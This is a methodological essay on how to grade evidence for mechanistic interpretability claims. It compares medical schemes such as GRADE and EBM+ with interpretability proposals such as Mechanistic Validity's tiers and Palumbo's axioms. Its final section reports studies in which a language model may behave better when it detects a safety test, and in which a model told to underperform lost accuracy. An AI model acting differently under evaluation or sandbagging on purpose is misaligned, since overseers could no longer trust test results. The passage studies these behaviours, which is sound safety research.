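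Mechanisms therefore enter GRADE through indirectness, by helping reviewers judge whether a trial's result will carry over to different patients. An opinion piece from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine defends a similar role, arguing that mechanisms aren't evidence themselves but help researchers form hypotheses and interpret evidence from elsewhere. The covid-19 panel seems to have gone further, since the laboratory results were its main reason for reversing the advice.

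In the Oxford levels, Howick and colleagues rank mechanisms as a reason to believe that a treatment helps patients. They don't rank experiments that test whether a mechanism exists. The mechanism is the conclusion of a circuit claim, so the levels don't imply that interpretability experiments are bottom-level evidence. The nearest equivalent to mechanism-based reasoning is inferring from a circuit how the model will behave on untried inputs. The safety team that Barez and colleagues imagined reasoned this way when it declared a model safer after inspecting 1,000 features. The record of surrogate outcomes in medicine is a good reason to test the behaviour too.

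### Grading the mechanism itself

Some philosophers of medicine reject the low ranking of mechanistic evidence. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) argue that evidence of mechanisms complements evidence of correlation and should not be ranked below it. Several of them later turned this argument into a procedure called EBM+ (for evidence-based medicine) in the book with Parkkinen.

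Parkkinen and colleagues divide the claim that A causes B into two parts: that A and B are correlated, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the size of the correlation. Assessors rate the quality of the evidence for each part on GRADE's four levels, then combine quality with the degree of confidence that the evidence supports to give each claim one of seven statuses.

| Status | Quality of the evidence | What it supports |
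|---|---|---|
| Established | High | High confidence that the claim is true |
| Provisionally established | Moderate | High confidence that the claim is true |
| Arguably true | Moderate or better | Significantly more confidence in the claim than in its negation |
| | Low | High confidence that the claim is true |
| Speculative | Any | None of the other statuses applies |
| Arguably false | Moderate or better | Significantly more confidence in the negation than in the claim |
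| | Low | High confidence that the claim is false |
| Provisionally ruled out | Moderate | High confidence that the claim is false |
| Ruled out | High | High confidence that the claim is false |

Quality here means stability, or how unlikely further research is to change the assessors' confidence. Parkkinen and colleagues imagine evidence that justifies 75% confidence in a claim, when assessors know that further results will move the figure to either 50% or 100%. The assessors can't yet treat the claim as established, even provisionally. GRADE once defined quality in a similar way but dropped the definition because nobody is likely to do more research on some questions. Parkkinen and colleagues think the change was unnecessary, because quality depends on whether further evidence could in principle change the verdict, not on whether anyone is likely to collect it. That seems right for interpretability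 too, where a claim can go unchallenged simply because nobody has tried to replicate it.

For the patients in the original studies, the causal claim takes the lower of the two statuses:

status(A causes B) = min(status of the correlation, status of the mechanism)

If the correlation is arguably true but assessors have provisionally ruled out any mechanism, they provisionally rule out the causal claim too. Assessors can establish that a mechanism exists in two ways. They can confirm each of its crucial parts with laboratory studies, or they can rely on excellent clinical studies showing a substantial correlation that bias and confounding can't explain. The second way works even for a drug whose workings are unknown, because something must link the drug to the recovery. But an interpretability researcher can't use it to support a claim about a particular circuit, because it shows only that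 some mechanism exists.

Parkkinen and colleagues suggest rating laboratory evidence by asking whether scientists understand the method and its biases, whether independent methods give the same result, how the experimental system differs from a human being, and whether the mechanism still operates when background conditions change. These questions suit neural networks fairly well. Tigges and colleagues partly answered the question about independent methods by finding similar sentiment directions with five methods, although all five used activations from the same small model. The drop from template reviews to real ones is relevant to the question about background conditions.

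The scale still requires a lot of judgement. Assessors have to decide which parts of a mechanism are crucial, and a claim counts as established only when it meets "community standards" for treating it as evidence for other claims. Interpretability researchers haven't agreed on such standards, and would need to before they could use the top grade.

### Do medical grades work?

For a grade to be useful, two competent reviewers must usually agree on it, and high-graded results should hold up better over time than low-graded ones. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2015) tested both properties for a US version of GRADE that calls its lowest level "insufficient". Gartlehner belongs to the GRADE Working Group, so the test was not adversarial.

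The team began with 50 bodies of evidence, from 37 Cochrane reviews, that the Cochrane reviewers had graded as high. Each contained more than eight randomised trials. The team pooled only the earliest trials on each question, for example the first four and then the first six, and wrote up each partial set for grading, which produced 160 documents. Thirteen professional reviewers graded them, two to a document, without knowing how the evidence had turned out. The team counted an early estimate as stable if it agreed with the final one in statistical significance and was similar in size, using three alternative definitions of "similar".

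Agreement between the two graders was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.68. Gartlehner and colleagues call that moderate. The graders had taken part in a calibration exercise, and their documents already included the Cochrane reviewers' judgements about bias, which are among the hardest to make. Agreement might well be lower when reviewers start from the original papers. But six of the thirteen graders had used GRADE on no more than five reviews, and more experienced graders might do better.

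Judgements about bias vary a great deal in practice. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues report that reviewers often disagree when they use RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for judging bias in trials. They also compare three reviews that considered a study to be at high risk of bias if it had at least one, two or three serious flaws, respectively. They doubt that anyone will ever know which threshold is correct.

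The grades predicted stability poorly. In an earlier survey, 208 experts expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to remain stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. The experts expected no more than 33% of "insufficient" estimates to remain stable, but 54% did, even under the strictest definition. Estimates graded moderate remained stable about as often as expected.

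Gartlehner and colleagues also calculated a concordance index. Pair every estimate that stayed stable with every estimate that changed. The index is

C = (pairs in which the stable estimate had the better grade + ½ × pairs with equal grades) / all pairs.

A perfect grading scheme would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

This result is discouraging, but the test was harsh in some ways. Only 17 of the 160 documents received a high grade, so the 71% is 12 of 17 estimates. If two or three more had remained stable, the high grade would have met expectations. Ties also pull the index towards 0.5, and they are common because there are only four grades and about three quarters of the documents were graded moderate or low.

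The finding that low grades are too strict also needs some caution. The sample included only questions that eventually reached a high grade. This excluded questions on which trials kept disagreeing, where low-graded estimates would be most likely to change. The early trials were also included in the final estimate, which made agreement between early and final estimates more likely. And because the sample contained only randomised trials, it can't show whether observational studies should start with a low grade.

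An estimate can also remain stable but be wrong if every trial shares the same bias. GRADE does require reviewers to write down why they trust a result, so a reader can dispute each reason. But if interpretability researchers adopted grades, they would have little basis in medicine for treating a high grade as a prediction that later research won't overturn the claim.

### From patients to networks

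Doctors randomise because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. An interpretability researcher can run two exact copies of a network on the same prompt and ablate a component in one of them. The two runs differ only in what she changed, so the main reason for starting observational studies below randomised trials largely disappears. Under GRADE's starting levels, almost every ablation or patching study would start at "high". A scheme for networks would need starting levels that account for side effects of the intervention and compensation by other components.

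Imprecision also changes, because running another thousand prompts is much easier than recruiting another thousand patients. Researchers can often make a confidence interval as narrow as they like. More prompts wouldn't have helped with the disagreement that Mahale found, which came from the analysis settings, not a shortage of data.

Indirectness applies more easily to interpretability. A result from template reviews is indirect evidence about real ones, and a result from GPT-2 is indirect evidence about a commercial model. Researchers who have the second model's weights have an advantage over doctors, because they can look for the same mechanism in that model instead of arguing that it is probably similar.

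Inconsistency and publication bias are harder to assess because most circuit claims rest on one study. Inconsistency can only appear between studies, and Guyatt, Wang and colleagues recommend having at least ten before using statistical tests for publication bias. Under GRADE's rules, a circuit that one team described and nobody checked might not be marked down for either problem, while a circuit that three teams disagreed about would be. Medical researchers could count the missing antidepressant trials because companies had registered them with a regulator, but nobody knows how many failed searches for circuits have gone unpublished.

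Circuit researchers also have no agreed outcome to grade. They report faithfulness, lost accuracy or flipped predictions, and have no minimal important difference for any of these. In medicine, deaths per 1,000 patients means the same thing in every trial, and patients can say how large a difference matters to them. The right threshold for a circuit probably depends on its use. A circuit that accounts for 70% of a behaviour may be good enough to explain how GPT-2 picks a name, but it would be a poor basis for a deception monitor, because the model could deceive people in ways the circuit doesn't account for.

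## What would graded levels of evidence look like for interpretability?

The most detailed grading scheme for interpretability so far is Mechanistic Validity, a website whose overview page dates from May 2026. Like GRADE, it has named levels and conditions for moving a claim up or down. Its main pages list no author, and it doesn't seem to have an accompanying paper, so it has probably not been peer reviewed. Although no recognised group backs the scheme, it is worth examining closely because its rules are specific enough to apply and criticise.

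The scheme applies to claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". It sorts existing types of experiment, such as ablation and activation patching, by the part of a claim that each can support.

### Five ways a claim can fail

Social scientists distinguish several kinds of validity when they judge a causal study. The site's creators adapted four of these and added a fifth. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* lists 27 criteria under them:

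- Construct validity: does the claim concern a definite thing, which evidence could show not to exist? "The sentiment circuit" fails if it only means "whatever components our method found".
- Measurement validity: does the instrument give the same result twice, and a clearly better score than a random baseline?
- Internal validity: do the experiments show that the component produces the behaviour under the tested conditions?
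- External validity: does the result hold for other prompts, other strengths of intervention and other models?
- Interpretive validity: does the description fit the evidence? An ablation can show that a head matters for choosing a name, but not that the head "moves names".

Each type depends on the ones before it. Suppose an interchange intervention scores 0.48, which seems like causal evidence, but the same test scores 0.44 with random vectors. The problem is in the measurement, and more interventions of the same kind won't fix it.

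### Five tiers

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five tiers. To reach one, a claim must meet all of its conditions and those of every tier below.

| Tier | Minimum evidence it adds |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablating the mechanism changes the behaviour more than ablating random components of the same size, and the effect is large enough to matter |
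| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism reproduces the behaviour largely by itself and affects it far more than unrelated behaviours; the result holds across at least two of prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds |
| Triangulated | At least two methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism; it appears on two new sets of prompts or in two model sizes; at least two of its predictions have succeeded in tests by different methods |
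| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new quantitative prediction, and have tested where the mechanism stops working; all five validity types pass |

To show sufficiency at the third tier, a circuit needs a minimum faithfulness score. If the full model scores m(M) on the task and the circuit alone scores m(C), the researcher states a threshold τ and checks that

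m(C) / m(M) ≥ τ.

The result depends on what replaces the rest of the network, so the method of ablation is part of the claim.

For triangulation, researchers report how much the circuits found by different methods overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of components found by both methods divided by the number found by at least one. If two methods each pick ten heads and agree on eight, the similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67, and the eight shared heads are the "robust core" in the site's terminology. Two versions of activation patching don't count as different methods, because they could fail for the same reason.

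The weakest type of validity sets a ceiling on the tier. If each type of evidence permits a claim to rise only so far, then

tier ≤ min(construct, measurement, internal, external, interpretive).

If the instrument is unreliable, for example, a claim stays at Proposed no matter how impressive its other results are. The site's creators reject a single score such as 0.73 because an average would let a lot of one kind of evidence hide the absence of another.

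Two verdicts fall outside the tiers. A claim is "underdetermined" when rival explanations predict the existing evidence about equally well. For example, a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions may track which variable goes with which argument, or it may just copy from a fixed position, and nobody has run the prompts for which the two explanations predict different results. A claim is "disconfirmed" when one of its predictions fails, when the effect turns out to be an artefact of the method, or when the thing it names cannot be separated from something else.

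A full verdict contains more than the tier. Suppose researchers ablate one layer of a model and it gets worse at predicting the sentiment of film reviews, while a random control has little effect. They might report the claim as Causally suggestive, with necessity as the strongest evidence and sufficiency as the weakest. They would say that the next experiment needed is to test whether the layer can produce the behaviour by itself, and that the claim covers only one model and English film reviews. They would also state the level of description, such as which components matter or what operation they perform. This is far more useful to a reader than the tier alone, and authors could adopt the format without the tiers.

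### Three findings on the scale

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* grades 13 published claims. Two are Validated, one is Triangulated, seven are Causally suggestive (including the GPT-2 name circuit) and three are only Proposed.

Sparse-autoencoder features are near the bottom, between Proposed and Causally suggestive. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of these features rates them weak on all five types of validity. It's circular to support a feature's "deception" label by showing that the feature activates on deceptive text, because the label came from those texts. A second autoencoder trained from a different random start learns mostly different features.

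The best evidence comes from clamping, which means holding a feature at a chosen strength while the model writes. Clamping a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge reliably produces text about bridges, but the effect is clear only at about five times the feature's typical activation, and at ten times the text becomes incoherent. Such experiments show what the feature can do when amplified, but not what it does in ordinary use. The site's creators accept that many features may be real, but object that researchers haven't tested them the way they test circuits.

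Induction heads are the highest-ranked finding in full-sized language models. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Marta Kowalski" and "Marta" comes up again, the head makes "Kowalski" more likely. A head in an earlier layer records at each token what the previous token was. The induction head uses that record to find the token that followed "Marta" last time, and copies it. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of induction heads grades this account as Triangulated because evidence from attention patterns, weights, training and ablation all supports it.

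The original paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), had a more ambitious aim. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text. They analysed 34 models and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They found that induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which most of this ability appeared. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted too.

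"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also graded its own evidence, years before the Mechanistic Validity website did. It rated the evidence "strong, causal" for the claim that induction heads account for some in-context learning in small models, but only "medium, correlational" for the claim that they account for most of it in large ones. Under Mechanistic Validity's rules, a claim with only correlational evidence stays at Proposed. The paper therefore contains one claim near the top of the scale and a more ambitious one at the bottom. The label "Induction heads: Triangulated" would mislead anyone who didn't check which claim the grade was for.

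Modular addition is at the top. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. In their account, the network turns each input into positions on several circles, using sines and cosines with frequencies wₖ = 2πk/113. It combines them with trigonometric identities, and for every possible answer c it adds up

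cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so the network picks the c with the largest total.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of this result describes the algorithm as accounting for all of the model's computation. Limiting the grade to one small network and one task is reasonable, but the site's creators tested that limit poorly. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* uses multiplication as the case outside the boundary, and nobody would expect a network trained only on addition to multiply. Changes in training would be a better test. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to add in qualitatively different ways. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues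 that these networks all converge on the same solution. A finding can evidently have the top grade while researchers still disagree about how far it extends.

### Inconsistent grades

The site's grading is inconsistent across its pages. *Verdicts* ranks Triangulated above Mechanistically supported, but *The Five Validity Types* reverses the order. The latter page also states that no published paper has reached Validated, although *Case Studies* gives two findings that grade. A GPT-2 circuit for comparing years and the heads that stop a model from wrongly repeating tokens are both graded Mechanistically supported on one page and Causally suggestive on another. The Python circuit is the prime example of an underdetermined claim, but the case studies list it as Causally suggestive.

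The grade for induction heads also breaks the weakest-link rule. Their internal validity is rated Mechanistically supported, which should have kept the overall verdict below Triangulated. Some of this looks like the result of an unfinished revision, since the verdict would follow the rule under the reversed order. Anyone using the scheme would still have to decide which of the conflicting pages to follow.

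A revision could fix those errors, but the design of the tiers is also flawed because it mixes the strength of the evidence with the strength of the claim. If ten teams used ablation in ten models to confirm that a certain head contributes to a behaviour along with many others, that modest claim would remain Causally suggestive, because the next tier requires the mechanism to reproduce the behaviour more or less alone. Under GRADE, reviewers who make a more modest claim from the same trials can be more certain of it. Mechanistic Validity offers no higher tier for a more modest claim, which is odd for a scheme meant to discourage overclaiming. Olsson and colleagues avoided the problem by grading "some" and "most" separately.

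They also combined evidence in nearly the opposite way to Mechanistic Validity, which limits a claim by its weakest type of evidence. Each entry in their summary reflects the strongest argument for that version of the claim. This makes sense when several lines of evidence independently support the same conclusion, but it would be a mistake if the other lines depended on one of them, such as the reliability of the instrument.

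### Letters and colours

Lan and colleagues would let software do the combining. They propose probabilistic soft logic, in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1 and weighted rules connect the statements. In an appendix they sketch letter grades for the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary parts. If F measures the mismatch between a circuit C and the full model M, a minimal circuit satisfies

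F(M, C without k) > F(M, C) for every component k in C.

In other words, the match gets worse whichever component you take out.

Soft logic adds up doubts, whereas a weakest-link rule counts only the largest. If A and B have values a and b, the standard form gives "A and B" the value max(0, a + b − 1). Suppose a rule states that a circuit is minimal if the ablations were sound and the prompts were representative. If an auditor gives those conditions 0.9 and 0.7, the rule supports the claim up to 0.6. With three conditions at 0.7 each, the support drops to 0.1, while a weakest-link rule would leave it at 0.7. It seems right that several moderate doubts should count for more than one, but if all three come from the same small set of prompts, the formula counts one problem three times.

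The proposal's main attraction is that grades would stay current. If a later study refuted an assumption, the system would lower the grade of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. But the rules' weights would be hard to set. Software can learn them from data, but there is no large collection of circuit claims already known to be true or false. Letter grades also need fixed cut-offs, or two auditors could give the same score different grades. Lan and colleagues treat the scores as suggestions for people to check, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

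The survey by Barez and colleagues uses a much simpler label. In its overview of methods, citations to formally published work are orange and citations to work without peer review are green. The contents page calls this system "Citation Evidence Levels", but publication is a poor guide to evidence in this field. Lan and colleagues point out that the two teams' conflicting accounts of networks trained on group operations had both passed peer review, so both would be orange. The paper on induction heads would presumably be green because it appeared on a website run by Anthropic researchers, though it describes one of the best-supported mechanisms in the field. "Publication status" would be a more accurate name for the system, since the colours show whether outside reviewers have seen a paper.

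### Error rates instead of levels

Other researchers would rather measure how well an explanation fits than assign it a level. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) goes further and requires a complete account of the algorithm, written as a human-readable program.

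They cut the network into steps and match each one to a step of the program. Because the network works with activations and the program with symbols, they need two translations. The function αᵢ turns the activations after step i into symbols, and γᵢ turns symbols back into activations. Then they test the explanation in four ways:

| | Do the symbols inside match? | Does the final answer stay the same after substitution? |
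|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps up to this point | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

Palumbo and colleagues call these requirements axioms. Prefix equivalence, for example, requires that for a random input x

Pr[αᵢ(first i steps of the network on x) = first i steps of the program on α₀(x)] ≥ 1 − ε,

where α₀ turns the raw input into symbols and ε is the error rate. Testing single steps isn't enough because errors can build up. If ten steps are each wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on half of them.

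Palumbo and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. They concluded that its first block lists the clauses and that 34 neurons in its second block then test combinations of values. The first part of this account matched the network on all 80,000 test formulas, ignoring the order of terms within a clause. They reported the mismatch rate, ε, as 0.0000374 rather than zero because they always give the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

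Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron becomes active if any combination from a certain set satisfies the formula. The other used decision trees, which allow more complicated conditions. The trees predicted which neurons would be active with an error rate of 18.2%, compared with 30.9% for the simple description. But when they replaced the neurons' real activity with what each description predicted, the network's answer changed on 0.29% of formulas with the simple description and 1.28% with the trees. A single grade would hide the fact that the better description depends on whether you want to know what the neurons are doing or what the network will answer.

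Palumbo and colleagues also checked the account of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had provided evidence similar to the two tests of single steps, but none for the tests of several steps together. Palumbo's team ran all four tests and found a perfect match, with ε at 0.000335. But they got this result only by treating different values at the middle step as equal whenever those values led to the same later results. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate was 1. The algorithm predicts the network's answers, but it doesn't capture everything the network computes to reach them. Mechanistic Validity's claim of "no unexplained variance" is therefore too strong, even for its best example.

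The method requires someone to first write a complete program for the network's behaviour, which is feasible for a tiny network with one task but much harder for a commercial language model. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A regulator would still have to decide whether an error rate of 4% was acceptable.

### Explanations that change during the research

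The trade-off between the two descriptions of the neurons involves what philosophers call explanatory virtues, qualities such as simplicity that make one explanation better than another. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions that any explanation in the field must meet. It must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real things inside the network, trace a chain of causes step by step, and make predictions that could fail. A probe that reads sentiment from a layer would not meet the causal condition. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), proposes a framework of virtues for judging explanations.

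The virtues of an explanation can conflict, so they don't yield a single ranking. A researcher can often make an explanation more accurate by adding exceptions, but this makes it less simple, and nothing in the network determines how much simplicity to give up for one extra point of accuracy. A grading scheme could use the four conditions as an entry test, but two explanations that pass may each be better for a different purpose.

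Hu and colleagues object to a fixed sequence and do not want researchers to use their principles as a "static checklist". Besides distinguishing decodable from used information and causal relevance from causal role, they ask researchers to consider how much of a result depends on the measurement. They also want researchers to treat the choice of unit (neuron, feature, circuit or something larger) as a hypothesis, and to find out how the parts depend on one another. Researchers can take up these questions in any order and return to them later.

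One of their examples, from neuroscience, shows how a fixed order can go wrong. When mice are about to make a movement, both halves of one brain region show characteristic activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered with help from the other. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. A researcher who tested either half alone might conclude that it was unnecessary. Language models also compensate for ablations, and Mechanistic Validity makes necessity the first requirement for leaving Proposed. A mechanism with a good backup could therefore stay at that lowest level until someone ablated the mechanism and its backup together.

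Sparse autoencoders raise a similar difficulty. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual features changed between training runs while the larger subspaces they occupied stayed the same. The low grade for features may therefore be correct, and the remedy may be to make a claim about subspaces instead of collecting more evidence about features. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order*, researchers define their claim before they choose their instruments. This protects well against naming a circuit after whatever they happen to find, but it works only if they can revise the definition later and start the grading again.

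The conflict is smaller if each grade belongs to a particular version of the claim, because the claim can then stay fixed during one test and change before the next. Hu and colleagues' approach suits people who are still working out what a network does. A regulator who has to decide this month whether to trust a deception monitor needs an assessment of the current version of the claim, with its gaps listed.

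So far there is little sign that anyone has used these designs beyond the people who proposed them.

| Design | What it assesses | How the evidence combines | Who assesses it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity | A claim about a mechanism | The weakest type of validity limits the tier | Anyone auditing a claim | 13 published claims, graded by the site's creators |
| Olsson and colleagues | Each version of a claim, by type of model | The strongest argument sets the rating | The paper's authors | Their own claims |
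| Lan and colleagues | A claim and the assumptions behind it | Weighted logical rules | Software, with human checks | A sketched example |
| Barez and colleagues | Publication status | No combination | The survey's authors | Citations in their survey |
| Palumbo and colleagues | A complete description of an algorithm | All four axioms must hold within the error rate | Researchers who run the tests | Two small networks |
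| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | An explanation | Four conditions, then several virtues | Researchers comparing explanations | No outside use known |
| Hu and colleagues | The steps from evidence to a claim | No levels; researchers revisit the questions | Researchers doing the study | Illustrations from earlier studies |

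## What should authors have to state about assumptions and scope?

A reader can't grade a claim, or dispute somebody else's grade, without knowing what the claim depends on. Two of the 2026 proposals would require authors to state this. Lin and Liu want a list of the assumptions behind every causal claim. Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-field checklist that also covers non-causal claims.

### Validating and identifying a mechanism

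Lin and Liu distinguish validation from identification. A validation score describes what happened in an experiment, for example that a patch changed the output or that a circuit reproduced 80% of the behaviour. Identification is the further argument that this result singles out the claimed mechanism. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, gives a definition for machine learning in science that also works here. Take every mechanism m that is compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions, and let q(m) be the answer it implies to some question. The evidence identifies the answer if

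q(m) = q(m′) for every such pair m and m′.

If patching a component changes a model's output, the model may normally use that component, or the patch may have activated a pathway that is usually dormant. Patching on more prompts wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can rule out the second by assuming that patches never activate dormant pathways, but their conclusion is then only as reliable as that assumption.

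Lin and Liu would have the main machine learning conferences add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. Number the assumptions in a section of the main text, and say what each one asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
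4. For each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The last option in the fourth item requires no experiment, so an author could comply by writing one sentence per assumption. Lin and Liu are stricter in their opening summary, where they ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption. A conference that adopts the protocol should probably require the stricter version.

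The assumptions depend on the method. Lin and Liu list these:

| Method | What the researcher assumes | What the usual score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The circuit includes every causal pathway; the patch doesn't activate a dormant one; the metric captures the behaviour of interest | The effect may flow through a parallel pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the model's own units; no unit splits into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; nothing causally relevant is missing | Steering shows that a feature matters, not that it is a basic unit |
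| Causal abstraction | The match between the network and a simpler causal model survives interventions; the search found a real match | A high score may be a product of the search |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a small part of the network; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept | A lack of effect may mean that the concept is spread out |

In causal abstraction, researchers write a simple causal model of the task, look for activations that correspond to its variables, and swap those activations between inputs to test whether the network responds as the causal model predicts.

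Some claims don't need every assumption in their row. "Patching this head changes the output on these prompts" follows from the experiment itself. But to claim "These heads are the circuit", authors must assume that no pathway is missing, and few could defend that assumption once they had written it down. When Lin and Liu apply their protocol to the GPT-2 name circuit, they attribute to its discoverers the assumption that the circuit includes every pathway for the task. Since the discoverers themselves reported backup heads, the honest response would be to weaken the claim.

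### An assumption that failed

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find a language model's basic units. A set of such units would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller meaningful parts). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by training eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

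They compared dictionaries by the cosine similarity between feature directions, and counted a feature in the larger dictionary as new if its best match in the smaller one scored below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) in the second-smallest dictionary were new relative to the smallest, though Lin and Liu report about a third. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, but adding the new features to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information it lacked.

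A dictionary with half as many entries predictably leaves things out, but larger dictionaries also merge concepts, which is more damaging. Training favours autoencoders that use few features at once, so a large one may learn a single feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". When Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary, many of the directions split into recognisable parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the study covered just two models and no very large dictionaries. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that a bigger dictionary will be closer to a set of basic units.

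These results undermine the claim that a feature is the model's own unit for Einstein, but not the claim that amplifying the feature makes the model write about him, which an intervention can show directly. Lin and Liu's fifth requirement is that authors draw this distinction in advance. They say that earlier papers never stated the assumption, which is a little unfair. As Leask and colleagues report, Bricken and colleagues had already seen features split in larger dictionaries, and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find the true set.

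Authors can check part of the assumption. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its entries. Authors can roughly test this by training a second copy from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that recur across runs carry most of the useful signal, while unstable ones contribute little. Authors could therefore limit their claims to features that recur.

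### The checklist applied to one paper

If a model can tell a safety test from ordinary use, it may behave better during the test and make the result misleading. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained probes on six sets of examples at each of its 80 layers. They preferred the layer 23 probe trained on yes-or-no questions about whether the model was in a test.

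The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts on an existing benchmark with an AUROC of 0.816. This is the probability that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, and the number of special characters alone scored 0.598.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. They told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%.

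The checklist from Joshi and colleagues could be filled in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | AUROC of a layer-23 probe on one benchmark; share of lost accuracy that steering recovers |
| Rung of the method | Association for the probe; intervention for steering |
| Rung of the claim | Unclear for "internally represent"; intervention for the steering claim |
| Rung check | The probe passes only if "represent" means "can be decoded"; steering passes |
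| Alternatives left open | The probe may detect the layout of benchmark questions; steering may just add noise that disrupts the instruction to do badly |
| Robustness tests | Random probes, prompt length, special characters, other sets of prompts, four steering strengths |
| Limits of application | One model, benchmark questions and user queries; not stronger models or long agentic tasks |

Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" inconsistently, so the rung of a claim that uses the word is unclear. In their worked example on refusal, they also warn that a probe doesn't show that the model "represents" refusal. Authors can avoid the dispute by writing "can be decoded" instead.

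The original abstract says that the probe results suggest models "internally represent this distinction", and that the probes correctly classify current safety evaluations. In fact, the probe labelled 100%, 94% and 81% of the prompts in three deception datasets as test-like, but only 37% in a fourth. The abstract also mentions the partial success of the relevant autoencoder features, but not the failure of the probe's direction or the success of the emoticons. An abstract that followed the checklist might read:

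> A linear probe can distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (AUROC 0.816 on one benchmark). This is an association, and the probe may be responding to the prompts' layout. It classified most prompts in three of four deception datasets as tests, but only 37% in the fourth. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the accuracy the model lost when told to underperform. Sparse-autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but an apparently unrelated feature recovered almost as much. The results cover one model, benchmark questions and user queries.

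This is less exciting, but someone who read nothing else would have a fair idea of what the experiments found.

However, none of the checklist's seven fields covers how many analyses the researchers tried. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers by its score on the same benchmark for which they report 0.816. Picking the highest of many scores tends to inflate the reported result, and their random probes don't correct for this because they came only from the layer already chosen.

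### Finding out where a claim stops

The seventh field is a scope declaration. Nguyen and colleagues could have filled it in from their limitations section, where they warn that the results may not extend to more advanced models or long coding tasks. This warning is sensible, but any author can write one like it without doing any work, and readers can't learn from it where the claim fails.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, looked for such a failure in a smaller Llama model. Devbunova trained a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, then had a language model rewrite user messages in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the conversational prompts from an evaluation dataset. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding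 to layout, not style. When both classes in the training data included both layouts, the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%.

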